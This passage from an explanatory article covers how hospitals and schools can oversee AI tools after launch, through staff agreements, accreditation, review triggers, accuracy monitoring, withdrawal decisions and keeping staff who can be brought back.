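Agreements with staff can also help. At UC Davis Health, the nurses' union contract allowed their representative, Melissa Beebe, to request formal talks before the BioButton sensors arrived. The nurses could ask how quickly they would have to respond to alerts, but Beebe says managers had few clear answers. A stronger agreement could require the hospital to state how many hours the new work will take and who will do it.

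Accreditation could add some outside pressure. HIT Consultant reports that in June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a certification for responsible use of AI that covers safety monitoring and staff training. It is voluntary, so the hospitals most likely to neglect this work may not apply.

A school system that cuts support could agree in advance to hold a review if, for example, practice time stays 25 percent below the previous year's level for four weeks. In Rajasthan, where use halved, that rule would have triggered a review within about a month. Without a rule, managers may keep waiting for use to recover by itself.

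Measuring only how much a tool is used can miss a fall in its accuracy. UW Health, an American health system, has a tool that drafts notes from doctors' conversations with patients. After a change to a template, the accuracy of the diagnosis codes in the notes fell from 79 to 35 percent, but doctors could have kept using the tool as much as before. Staff who monitored the notes found the problem, redesigned the template and gave doctors more training. Wang and Wang therefore recommend deciding who has the time and authority to respond, and which results should trigger a change or a review of whether to stop. They don't suggest particular thresholds, because no study has validated any.

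A review may conclude that the system should be withdrawn too. Wang and Wang documented one permanent shutdown, of an information chatbot at a government hospital in Southeast Asia. Staff in each department had to update its content on top of their other work. Few people used it and it overlapped with other systems, so the hospital closed it in February 2025, 14 months after its launch. Hiring more people to support it would probably have been a waste.

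If the review finds that the staff were needed, the organisation must be able to bring them back. That will be difficult if it has already spent the savings or if the assistants have found other jobs. It could hold back part of the first year's savings and cut hours before it cuts posts, so that somebody who knows the work is still there if the hours need to be restored.
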